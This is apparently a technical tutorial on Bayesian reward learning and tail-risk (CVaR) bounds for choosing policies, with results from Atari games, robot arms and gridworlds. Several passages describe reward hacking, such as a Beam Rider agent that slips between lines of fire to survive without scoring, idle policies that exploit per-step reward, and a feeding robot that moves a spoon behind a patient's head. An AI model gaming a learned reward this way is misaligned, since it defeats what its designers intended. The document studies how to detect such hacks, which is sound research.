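
The following steps replace the choice of λ with a limit on tail performance, which is easier to discuss with the people a policy affects:

1. Before optimising anything, write down the worst acceptable tail average. Normalised regret is the easiest scale to explain, for example "no more than 30% of what a random policy would lose".
2. Infer the posterior under two or three reasonable priors and find the largest factor by which they disagree about the harmful hypotheses. Set α to at least 1 − 1/factor, or to 0.95 if the factor is below 20 and there is no reason to go lower.
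3. Check that α is affordable. If fewer than about 100 effective samples fall in the tail, draw more. If that is impossible, lower α and report that the more extreme tail remains unexamined.
4. Compute the frontier, list the distinct policies, and score them again on fresh samples.
5. Among the policies that meet the limit, take the one with the highest average. With a limit of −600 on CVaR, the navigating robot would take the middle route.
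6. If no policy meets the limit, collect more demonstrations or use a different method, as *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* advises when a guarantee is too low.
7. Repeat the choice with a neighbouring α, such as 0.9 or 0.99. If the policy changes, look at the hypotheses responsible and ask the user about them directly.
8. Bound the final policy on samples that played no part in steps 4 to 7, and report α, the limit and the alternatives.

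The threshold of 100 samples in step 3 is a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee a tight bound on CVaR. With the linear programme, an engineer can add the limit as a constraint and maximise the average instead of searching over λ, though the solution may then randomise between two routes. Step 7 is often the most valuable, because one answer about the grey patches can rule out or confirm the −500 hypothesis, and either result makes the exact value of α much less important.

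Someone still has to set the limit in step 1, and a user and a bystander may reasonably disagree about it. The comparison in step 2 covers only the priors that the engineer thought to try. If all of those priors exclude the user's true reward function, they can give similar results and still lead to an α that offers no protection.

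## Testing the bounds on policies unlike the demonstrations

An engineer most needs a bound when a policy does things nobody demonstrated, because the demonstrations then give little idea of what the human would think of it. Researchers have tested bounds on such policies mainly in Atari games, where they can hide the true score from the method and later compare it with the predictions.

### Why unfamiliar behaviour has a wide spread

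With a linear reward, a policy's value is w · μ. Its uncertainty therefore depends on how uncertain the weights are and on the size of the feature counts that multiply them. If Σ is the posterior covariance matrix, which records how much each weight varies and how pairs of weights vary together, then

**standard deviation of policy value = √(μᵀ Σ μ)**

Ranking one run above another provides information about the reward weights only along the difference between the two runs' feature totals. If all the runs contain the same amount of some feature, the rankings provide no information about its weight. Twelve runs can differ in at most 11 independent directions, and Bayesian REX uses 64 features, so the rankings leave at least 53 directions in which the posterior depends on little besides the prior. A policy that resembles the demonstrations has small feature counts in those directions, but one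 unlike them may have large counts.

Suppose a shooting game has two features, hits and idle steps. After the rankings, the weight of a hit has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. All the ranked runs had about ten idle steps, so the weight of an idle step is still very uncertain, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two weights are independent and normally distributed, the values are:

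| Policy | Hits | Idle steps | Average value | Standard deviation | Lower bound (α = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game | 50 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 22 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | −1,545 |

Doing nothing has the higher average and by far the lower bound. But if the standard deviation for idle steps were 0.004 instead of 0.1, the bound for doing nothing would be 34, above the bound for playing. Multiplying all of a policy's feature counts by ten multiplies its bound by ten, so extra length moves the bound further from zero without changing its sign.

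### Doing nothing in Beam Rider

In Beam Rider, the player shoots down enemy ships. Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true score and saved it after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 updates, giving four policies, A to D, of increasing quality. They noticed that policies with higher true scores also had longer games. If the learned reward were slightly positive for every step survived, a long game could have a high total reward even if the agent did the wrong thing. To test this, they added a policy that never acts and survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps.

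| Policy | Predicted average | Lower bound (α = 0.95) | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The policy that does nothing has the highest average learned reward, but it ranks last by a wide margin under the bound. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest using bounds to detect reward hacking, in which a policy collects a high learned reward without doing the intended task.

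The correct order of A to D is weaker evidence about unfamiliar behaviour. The demonstrations came from the same training algorithm as these four policies, run on the same true score, so the policies probably play much like the demonstrations. However, C and D score well above the best demonstration, which reached 1,332.

### A good policy with a very low bound

The results for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break layers of bricks, were less favourable. Brown and colleagues also evaluated a policy trained on the most probable reward. They then ranked one run from this policy above all twelve demonstrations and one run from the policy that does nothing below them, and sampled the posterior again.

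| Policy | True score | Average, before | Bound, before | Average, after | Bound, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Learned policy | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the extra rankings were added, an engineer who chose the policy with the highest bound would have picked D, which scores about a tenth as much as the learned policy. The bound for doing nothing, which in this game means never releasing the ball, was also far higher than the learned policy's. Choosing by the average would have led to the right choice here, although it led to the worst one in Beam Rider.

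Brown and colleagues think the learned policy's bound was probably low because the best demonstration scored only 32, so the demonstrations didn't show anyone breaking the top layers of bricks. The rankings therefore can't rule out a reward function under which the player should break only the lower layers. Given that evidence, a low bound is reasonable, even though the policy is excellent.

The two extra rankings corrected both errors. But they covered the same two policies whose bounds had been wrong, so the improvement mainly shows that the new posterior fits the new evidence. A third policy unlike the demonstrations might still get a misleading bound. In practice, an engineer should watch a policy with a high average and a very low bound before rejecting it, because one ranking can be enough to decide whether to reject it.

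The result for the learned policy also depends on the choice of features and how the weights are scaled. In their 2019 version of the method, Brown and Niekum used features trained on rankings alone and scaled the weights by their L1 norm instead of L2. In Breakout, the policy trained on that version's most probable reward scored 419.7 and had the highest bound, 75.7, while doing nothing had the lowest, −134.9. In Enduro, however, the policy with the highest score had the lowest bound of the six policies under the same version. A user without access to the true score has no obvious way to tell which features and scaling to trust.

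### Misbehaviour or mere length?

In Seaquest, a submarine game, length can make the bounds misleading. Doing nothing scores 0, but its bound was 842.5. The bounds for the four partly trained policies lay between 10.8 and 25.4, although the best of them scores 888. Adding a single ranking, with a 3,000-step stretch of inactivity in last place, lowered the bound for doing nothing to −578.2.

Runs with higher scores tend to last longer, so ranking runs by score also tends to rank them by length. A reward function that gives a small positive reward at every step therefore fits the rankings well. The rule from step one that the lowest-ranked demonstration can't have a negative total also favors such reward functions. Adding a constant to the reward for each step raises the total of a long run more than that of a short one. Brown and colleagues describe the rule as a simple shift in the range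 of returns that leaves the likelihood unchanged, but that assumes all runs have the same length.

Dividing each prediction by the policy's average length removes the direct effect of length. The table shows the results per 1,000 steps in all five games for the policy that does nothing and for A, the weakest of the four trained policies.

| Game | Average, A | Average, doing nothing | Bound, A | Bound, doing nothing |
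|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 12.5 | 1.0 | 5.8 | −15.6 |
| Breakout | 7.4 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Enduro | 97.7 | 74.0 | 14.5 | −9.5 |
| Seaquest | 22.5 | 24.7 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Space Invaders | 82.0 | 37.3 | 37.4 | 7.5 |

Per step, doing nothing has a lower bound than A in every game, so the posterior does distinguish inactivity from play. But its average per step is also lower than A's in every game except Seaquest, so detecting inactivity mostly doesn't require looking at the tail. In Beam Rider, the gap between the average and the bound is 64 times as wide for doing nothing as for D. A factor of 34 comes from the number of steps, and a factor of only 1.9 from greater uncertainty per step.

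Length also affects the Breakout result. The policy that does nothing ran for 7,000 steps there, not 99,994. If the game had continued to the emulator's limit with the screen unchanged, that policy's bound would have been about 14, higher than that of any partly trained policy.

Dividing by length is a useful check, but it would be a poor general rule because surviving is often part of playing well. Per 1,000 steps in Breakout, the learned policy scores slightly more than D (46 against 40), but its bound is still lower (−42 against 6). Its low bound therefore comes mainly from what it does in each step, not from how long it plays.

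One of the researchers also played Space Invaders in eight styles. The runs rank in the same order by bound as by length, except that two runs of nearly equal length are swapped. The run spent hiding behind a barrier without shooting had a bound of 39.0 and a score of 0, while the run that shot only every other column of aliens had a bound of 25.9 and a score of 315. When Brown and colleagues used only the first 600 steps of each run, the three styles with the highest scores had the three highest bounds, though the second and third were in the wrong order.

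Another equal-length test, in Beam Rider, used the first 2,000 steps of three policies. One policy had learned to stay alive without scoring by moving back and forth between two enemy lines of fire.

| Policy | Predicted average | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649 |
| Slips between lines of fire | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2 |

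The reward hack has the lowest bound, and its length does not account for this. However, the policy learned the hack from the reward of an earlier version of Bayesian REX, so it was not trained to exploit the posterior used to compute its bound. The policy trained on the current version's most probable reward comes closer to that, and its bound is twice that of a policy with three times its score. This is similar to the optimism described in step four, since training pushes the policy toward whatever the learned reward overvalues. Drawing new samples from the same posterior wouldn't correct it.

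The substitutes for a posterior that need less computation also had problems with game length. An ensemble of five networks gave doing nothing a lower bound than policies A to D in all five games. But in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest it also gave D a lower bound than A, although D plays far better, so it seems to have penalised long games in general. Dropout made the opposite error in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest, where it gave doing nothing a higher bound than all four trained policies.

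### Human players in Beam Rider and Enduro

Brown and colleagues also recorded human runs in which the player deliberately misbehaved. Every run lasts 1,000 steps in Beam Rider and 3,325 in Enduro, where the score is the number of cars passed.

| Game | Style of play | Predicted average | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Plays well | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
| Beam Rider | Plays badly | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
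| Beam Rider | Moves and shoots, but tries to miss | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| Beam Rider | Seeks enemy bullets, never shoots | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Enduro | Plays well | 246.7 | −113.2 | 177 |
| Enduro | Passes cars, then lets them pass | 230.0 | −130.4 | 44 |
| Enduro | Stays next to the last car | 190.8 | −160.6 | 0 |
| Enduro | Rams other cars | 148.4 | −214.3 | 0 |

The bounds and the averages both rank every run correctly. The run in which the player pretends to play Beam Rider is the most informative, because it looks busy and is as long as the others. The low prediction for this run suggests that the learned reward depends on hitting enemies and not just on moving and firing.

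In Enduro, the good human driver has a bound of −113.2, well below the −31.7 for doing nothing for 3,322 steps. An engineer who required a bound above −100 would therefore reject the skilled driver and accept the policy that does nothing. Policy C, a computer player, has a bound of 135.8, even though it scores 145 and the human scores 177. The human and the policy that does nothing have almost the same predicted average, but the bound is 360 below the average for the human and 278 below it for doing nothing. The demonstrations came from computer agents, and a person presumably drives in ways that those agents don't.

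This comparison has two weaknesses. It assumes the same posterior was used for both groups, and it sets a single human run against averages over 100 games.

### Correct rankings without tested coverage

These experiments test whether the bounds rank policies correctly, not whether the bounds are true. Policy D's bound of 31.5 in Beam Rider does not mean that D will score at least 31.5 points, because the sampled weights have a fixed length and the predictions are therefore in arbitrary units. Brown and Niekum note that the scale of the true reward is unknown, so the results are most useful for comparing policies.

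Testing coverage would require weights that reproduce the game score from the 64 features. A researcher could fit such weights, scale them to unit length, and count how often a policy's value under them reaches its bound. If no weights fit well, the features omit something that affects the score, and the stated 95% confidence has no clear meaning for that game.

Because the units are arbitrary, an engineer also can't set a fixed threshold for deployment. The engineer could instead compare a new policy with one whose quality is already known, but the Enduro results show that this comparison can fail when the two policies behave differently.

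### A robot arm meets an unfamiliar region

Javed and colleagues tested whether optimising for the tail, instead of only measuring it, leads a policy to avoid unfamiliar things. Their simulated robot arm, Reacher, has to move its tip to a target. PG-BROIL learned from five comparisons between demonstrations. In these demonstrations, a red region was always far from the target, and the arm never entered it. The researchers then moved the target to random positions, so the red region sometimes lay between it and the arm.

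| Method | Steps in red region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX (average reward) | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL (α = 0.9, λ = 0.15) | 1.7 | 102.0 |

These are averages over three training runs with 100 test episodes of 200 steps each. GAIL and RAIL also mostly stayed out of the region but, unlike PG-BROIL, they rarely reached the target. The standard deviations are large (7.2 steps in the region for PG-BROIL and 35.0 for Bayesian REX), and three training runs is a small sample.

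The policies were trained in the changed environments before they were evaluated, so the experiment tests the use of a learned reward in a new situation. It doesn't test how an already trained policy performs when its environment changes unexpectedly.

The reward had two features, one for being at the target and one for being in the red region. All the sampled rewards gave the target a strongly positive weight, but the weight for the region ranged from −1 to +1. The region's average weight was positive, so the policy for the average reward could gain by entering it. The positive average was probably an accident of sampling. A weight of +0.5 for the region fits the demonstrations exactly as well as −0.5, so the exact average is zero unless the prior favours one sign. Javed and colleagues kept only 20 samples, and a different 20 could have had a negative average, in which case the average-reward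 policy would have stayed out too. PG-BROIL has the advantage of not depending on the sign of the sample average, because some of the samples in its tail will almost always penalise the region.

PG-BROIL succeeded because the researchers had supplied a feature that marked the region. If the only feature had been the target, no reward hypothesis would have distinguished the region from the rest of the table. Crossing it would have added nothing to the spread of values, so the objective would not have favored a path around it.

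### The cost of avoiding the unknown

A rule that avoids unfamiliar states will also avoid the good ones among them. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which only one tile's reward is unknown. A single demonstration is consistent with either crossing that tile or going around it. With QVIRL's average reward, the shortcut through the tile is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. When they subtract two standard deviations from the reward, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7 and the robot takes the detour.

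The 100 random grids from step one measure the effect on a larger scale. Five demonstrations of five steps each cover at most 25 of a grid's 64 tiles. The table compares the optimal policy for the true reward with a cautious one that maximises the average over the worst 10% of ValueWalk's samples. Scores are on the same scale as in step one.

| Policy | True reward | Average over posterior | Average over worst 10% |
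|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| Cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Random | 0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

The best possible policy scores much closer to random behaviour than to the cautious policy in the tail of the posterior. It crosses tiles that the demonstrations never reached, where the posterior assigns some probability to negative rewards. Rejecting it is reasonable given the evidence, because even its average reward over the posterior is far lower than the cautious policy's. But the cautious policy misses about a quarter of the achievable reward, which only more evidence could recover.

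These grids also give the best evidence so far on coverage away from the demonstrations, because QVIRL's accurate 90% intervals in step one were mostly for tiles that no demonstration had reached. But the researchers drew the true rewards from the distribution they used as the prior. On a tile with no evidence, the interval comes mostly from the prior, so it should be right about 90% of the time almost by construction.

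Neural networks don't automatically produce a wide spread in unfamiliar states. QVIRL's training shapes the posterior only in states for which it has data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding states from other sources, such as trial runs of the learned policy. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* found that a learned reward for reasoning steps was less reliable on unseen problems, and even less so when they came from a different data set. Its rewards were also too high, which is more dangerous than too low when an agent seeks high rewards.

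*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues against penalising uncertainty at all. In its simplest experiment, an agent chooses between two options but has data on only one. An agent that averages over the possibilities tries the unknown option briefly, then keeps whichever is better. It does only slightly worse than a cautious agent when the unknown option is worse, and outperforms it when the unknown option is better. The paper also proves that on data this lopsided, the policy with the best average performance beats the cautious one by a guaranteed margin.

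That argument holds only if the agent sees its rewards. An agent that has only a posterior over reward functions can break the top bricks in Breakout or enter the red region without finding out whether it should have. Trying the unfamiliar option is low-risk only if a person is watching and will rank the result, and if one bad attempt does little harm.

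## When the posterior itself is wrong

A bound depends on every assumption behind its posterior: the model of how people choose, the list of features, and the simulator that supplied the feature counts. If one of these is wrong, the posterior can be narrow and still be centred on the wrong reward function. Even the worst 5% of hypotheses then give the policy an acceptable value, so the tail appears to carry little risk.

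### How more data can make a bound worse

Suppose an engineer estimates a policy's value from n demonstrations with a standard error of 1/√n, and a false assumption makes the estimate 0.3 too high for any n. The 95% lower bound is the estimate minus a margin of 1.645/√n. Once n exceeds 30, the margin is smaller than 0.3, so the bound is above the true value on average.

| Demonstrations | Average position of the bound | Share of bounds that are true |
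|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 below the truth | 76% |
| 30 | level with the truth | 50% |
| 100 | 0.14 above | 9% |
| 400 | 0.22 above | less than 0.001% |

With little data, the margin is wide enough to cover the bias. As more data comes in, the posterior narrows, which gives the engineer every reason to trust the bound even though it is now almost always false.

### Trusting the demonstrator too much

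Brown and Niekum tested their bounds on demonstrators who took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one 20%. With the reliability parameter β set to 50, the bounds at α = 0.95 were tight but often lay below the true regret. With β above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound from feature counts. A β of 50 was an ordinary choice, since earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations.

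A small example shows how the bound fails. A demonstrator chooses 200 times between a white tile and a red one, with no later consequences. The true weights are −0.4 for white and −0.6 for red, so a red step gives 0.2 less reward. The demonstrator picks white 170 times. Under the softmax model, the estimate of β times the reward gap is ln(170/30), or about 1.73, so the estimated gap is about 1.73/β.

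| Assumed β | Estimated gap | 95% upper bound on the gap | Is the bound true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 1 (the maximum possible) | Yes, but uninformative |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.21 | Yes |
| 50 | 0.035 | 0.041 | No, the gap is 0.2 |

The weights can't all shrink to account for the slips, because their absolute values must sum to 1. Instead, the gap between them shrinks, so stepping on red looks almost harmless. The correct value of β is 8.7. Even the bound for β = 10 holds here only because the posterior is still wide enough after 200 choices. After about 300 choices in the same proportions, that bound would be false too.

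*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) gives a general reason why a high β is dangerous. Under the true reward, the probability that a person picks an option worse than the best one by Δ is at most e^(−βΔ). For Δ = 0.2, this bound is 14% at β = 10 and 0.005% at β = 50. A few such mistakes can therefore practically rule out the true reward.

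In their simulations, overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, so they advise erring on the low side. They also argue that a low β does little harm if the person chooses perfectly, because the true reward remains a best-fitting one at any β. However, their proof leaves out the softmax denominator. When it is included and β is finite, a reward that makes the chosen option win by a wider margin fits better than the true one.

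A low β can give some policies a false regret bound. With β = 2, the estimated weights in the example are about −0.07 for white and −0.93 for red. Under more than 95% of the posterior, the detour over seven white tiles then looks better than the shortcut over two white tiles and one red, so the bound on the detour's regret is 0. Under the true weights, the detour is worth −2.8 and the shortcut −1.4, so the bound is false. Ghosal and colleagues measured the regret from planning with the average reward, which wouldn't reveal this error.

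Measuring β is better than guessing it. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people four known reward functions, collected five responses to each, and chose the β that best explained the responses. On simulated softmax feedback, this did about as well as knowing the true β. In a study with seven people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which slippery controls made hard to give, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The method assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as reliably as their own. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives each judgement its own β based on how reliable that judgement is likely to be, which requires some way to tell which judgements are unreliable.

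An engineer who can't measure β can repeat the inference with half and twice the chosen value. If the bound changes a lot, it depends more on β than on the demonstrations.

### People who don't choose as the model assumes

No value of β exactly fits Brown and Niekum's noisy demonstrators. A softmax demonstrator rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, but one who acts at random a fifth of the time makes them as often as minor ones. Human errors are also systematic, which makes them harder to correct for.

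*Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of a simulated person's bias with inference that assumes a softmax with β = 10. Using the wrong model hurt inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, the person looks at most four steps ahead, so they head for a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. Under the softmax model, this is evidence that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one. A robot that copies the person then gets a low bound on its regret even though it misses most of the available reward.

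Fitting β helps with only some biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who cared mostly about the most intense moment, or who were too optimistic about where their actions would lead. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two groups but not for the optimists, whose best-fitting β varied across reward functions.

A good fit didn't guarantee a correct reward either. For extremely short-sighted people, the softmax model could reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, but many different rewards fit it about equally well, and the inferred reward was worse than the one from the correct model. So an engineer can't rely on predictive accuracy to expose a wrong model of choice.

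The posterior also depends on which options the robot assumes the person considered. Suppose a person hates red tiles but takes the shortcut because they don't know about the detour. A robot that assumes they considered both will conclude that red is less than five times as bad as white, when it may be fifty times as bad. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this kind of error, which can be catastrophic.

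Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be when the assumed model of how the agent chooses is only slightly wrong. They measured the distance between two rewards from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the softmax, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can shift the inferred reward by a distance of almost 1.

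The difficult cases are people to whom all policies are nearly equal in value. They act almost at random, so reversing their preferences barely changes their behaviour. Such a person loses little under any policy, so the theorem is less worrying for raw regret than for normalised regret, which scales weak preferences up to full size.

Another of their theorems concerns the discount factor. Given any reward, we can choose a number Φ for each state and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. For a person with discount factor γ, the added terms cancel along any path, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so behaviour stays the same. Suppose γ is 0.95 and Φ is 1,000 for one room and 0 elsewhere. If a robot plans with this reward and a discount factor of 0.94, the terms no longer cancel, and it gets an extra 10 every time it enters the room. Increasing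 Φ can make the error arbitrarily large, so no difference in the discount factor is small enough to be safe.

These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. A few features with bounded weights can't represent an arbitrarily large Φ, so the damage may be much smaller in practice. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

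They also report that a wrong β alone never changes how the inferred reward ranks policies. This is compatible with the noisy-demonstration test. Their result assumes a true softmax demonstrator, complete knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, and an inferred reward that can grow or shrink to absorb the error. A bound needs a fixed reward scale and depends on the width of the posterior, which β controls.

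The obvious remedy is a better model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe models with more realistic discounting and attitudes to risk, and attempts to learn the model of choice from data. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann identified a basic problem with learning the reward and the model together from the same behaviour. The hypothesis that a person wants something and pursues it well predicts the same actions as the hypothesis that she wants the opposite and always fails, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't reliably pick the right one. Telling them apart requires some evidence beyond that behaviour, such as tasks with known goals.

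### A danger the features can't represent

Suppose a robot can reach an exit over six white tiles and one lava tile, or over nine white tiles. The penalty for white is known to be 0.1 per tile. If the feature detector classifies lava as white, the first route is worth −0.7 and the second −0.9 under every hypothesis in the posterior. The routes' estimated values therefore have no spread, and the robot crosses the lava.

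If lava has its own feature but never appeared in the demonstrations, the posterior over its weight is the same as the prior. If that prior is flat from −1 to 1, the first route has an average value of −0.6 but a CVaR of −1.55 at α = 0.95. A robot that maximizes CVaR therefore takes the route of nine white tiles.

CVaR can't give this protection when the detector classifies lava as white, because the adversary from step two can only reweight existing hypotheses. Even the worst case over all the hypotheses is then −0.7.

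Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, tested a similar situation. A designer wrote a reward for a world of grass, dirt and targets, and the robot then encountered lava. In the simpler version, lava had its own indicator. The robot inferred that the designer's reward provided no information about lava, and risk-averse planning kept it away. The harder version had no lava indicator. The robot worked with raw observations, in which lava looked different from the other terrains, and still avoided the lava.

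A learned embedding can remove that difference. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes how a network can map familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same point. Any method that estimates uncertainty from the features will then be confident about both. Training encourages this mapping because discarding details that don't help with the training data simplifies the task. Bayesian REX can have the same problem because Brown and colleagues freeze its embedding, which leaves the posterior with no uncertainty about the features.

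One of their training exercises is to reconstruct the screen from the embedding, but this may not prevent such losses. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that reconstruction didn't stop some features of image classifiers from collapsing completely. Forcing the network to roughly preserve the distances between inputs worked better, but this may also preserve irrelevant features. In a test with handwritten digits, forcing the network to encode colour made it perform worse on coloured digits that differed from its training data.

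A person's behaviour can reveal that the robot's model is missing a feature. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's features don't include height above the table. With an ordinary posterior, the robot learns only which of its hypotheses is most likely to be right. Bobu and colleagues also infer β, jointly with the reward. If the person's corrections look almost random under every hypothesis, the inferred β is low, and the robot largely ignores them instead of drawing a confident but wrong conclusion.

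A low β could also mean that the person is clumsy, so it is a reason to investigate but does not establish the cause. The method also misses cases where a wrong hypothesis explains the corrections fairly well. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the set of hypotheses gets richer, and think only much more varied human input could expose it. Corrections also cannot reveal a danger that the person has never had to react to.

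### Features that always appeared together

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) designed tasks to study reward confusion in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In one task, a robot carries a glass of water to a goal. In every good run it stops at the goal and the water becomes calm, so the rankings can't show whether the person wants the robot at the goal or the water calm. The difference matters because the robot can calm the water anywhere by standing still, without reaching the goal.

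An exact posterior handles this well. Suppose the evidence shows that the two weights sum to 1 but not how the total is split, so the weight for calm water could be anything from 0 to 1. Ten steps at the goal with calm water are worth 10 under every hypothesis. Ten steps of standing still elsewhere are worth anything from 0 to 10, with an average of 5 and a CVaR of 0.25 at α = 0.95. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the same effect with two sensors that agreed in training. When the sensors later disagreed, a robot that took the designed reward literally followed one of them, while their risk-averse robot went to a target both agreed on.

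A single best-fitting reward has no such protection. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks for three simulated robots on more than 52,000 comparisons each. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Learned reward of the two policies (trained on learned, true) | Success rate (trained on learned, true) |
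|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0, 3.4 | 10%, 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 277.2, 124.0 | 60%, 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6, 10.3 | 1%, 97% |

The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well, but they gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded runs. The network learned to reward a low signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the patient's head. Optimisation took the robot to the states where the signed and absolute distances differ. A posterior over linear weights would help only if the absolute distance were among the features.

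High accuracy on held-out comparisons is not reassuring if they come from the same kind of runs as the training data. Tien and colleagues found cases where better validation accuracy went with worse policies. Comparing how strongly the features are correlated in the demonstrations and in the new policy's own runs is a more useful check. If two features were correlated in the demonstrations but no longer are in the new runs, the engineer should ask for a ranking of runs in which they differ.

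Choosing informative questions automatically only partly solves the problem. Chen and colleagues tested several ways of choosing comparisons, using a Bayesian neural network, which keeps an approximate posterior over its weights. In a task with lava, the average return was 8.7 with standard training, 13.3 when the algorithm chose the pairs expected to be most informative, and 17.7 with their own method, which places each new run in a complete ranking. Each placement implies a comparison with every other run, so the same number of questions yields much more evidence, but a single wrong answer can misplace a run relative to many others. In the simplest task, choosing informative pairs did worse than standard training (7.3 against 12.9). Each method was trained only five times, so the evidence for these differences is weak.

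### Feature counts from the wrong environment

Even a perfect posterior over rewards gives wrong policy values if the feature counts are wrong. Suppose a robot takes ten steps along a row of white tiles next to red ones. In the simulator, one step lands on red, but on the real floor, three do. With weights of −0.1 for white and −0.9 for red, the simulated value is −1.8 and the real one is −3.4. The simulated value is too high under every hypothesis in which red is worse than white, so the bound is also too high.

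Wrong dynamics can also distort the inference, because the softmax likelihood uses Q-values, which depend on where each action leads. Skalse and Abate proved that here, too, no error is small enough to be safe in the worst case. For example, an action that brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1 is worth 0 on average. An observer who believes the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 calculates −1, and multiplying both rewards by 100 multiplies the error by 100. Rankings of recorded runs avoid this problem because their likelihood does not use Q-values.

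This failure is the easiest to detect because checking feature counts requires no knowledge of the reward. The engineer can run the policy cautiously in the real environment and compare its feature counts with the simulated ones. If they differ, the engineer can multiply the new counts by the stored reward samples to get a new bound within seconds, as long as the inference didn't depend on the faulty simulator. A short trial can still miss rare events, such as a slip that happens once in 10,000 steps.

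### Approximate posteriors that are too narrow

Approximations that speed up sampling can also make the posterior's tail too thin. In the example with the glass of water, the two weights are strongly negatively correlated. Many variational methods fit a separate bell curve to each weight, ignoring the correlation. If the true posterior is normal with equal variances and a correlation of −0.99, the standard fit makes each weight's standard deviation about seven times too small. It makes the standard deviation of the difference between the weights ten times too small, and that difference is what matters when the robot stands still away from the goal.

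This may be partly why informative questions didn't reliably help Chen and colleagues, whose network also keeps an approximate bell-shaped distribution over its weights. The error can be large. AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward in almost half of the states in step one.

An engineer can test for this without human data by drawing rewards from the prior, simulating demonstrations with the assumed model of choice, running the approximate inference, and counting how many of the bounds hold. Brown and Niekum did something similar on their grids in step three. If too few bounds hold, the computation is at fault. A good result doesn't rule out any of the other problems in this section.

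### What the remedies assume

A tempered posterior gives the evidence less influence by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, so that 100 demonstrations count as, say, 30. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a similar device in one of their approximations, which treats the designer's reward as if it were β demonstrations. Tempering widens the posterior but leaves its peak in place, whereas lowering β in the softmax model also moves the estimate, as the tile example shows. In the example with a bias of 0.3, tempering would have to keep the effective number of demonstrations at or below 30 however many the engineer collected. The right limit depends on the size of the bias, which is unknown. Tempering also can't create spread for a feature missing from the model.

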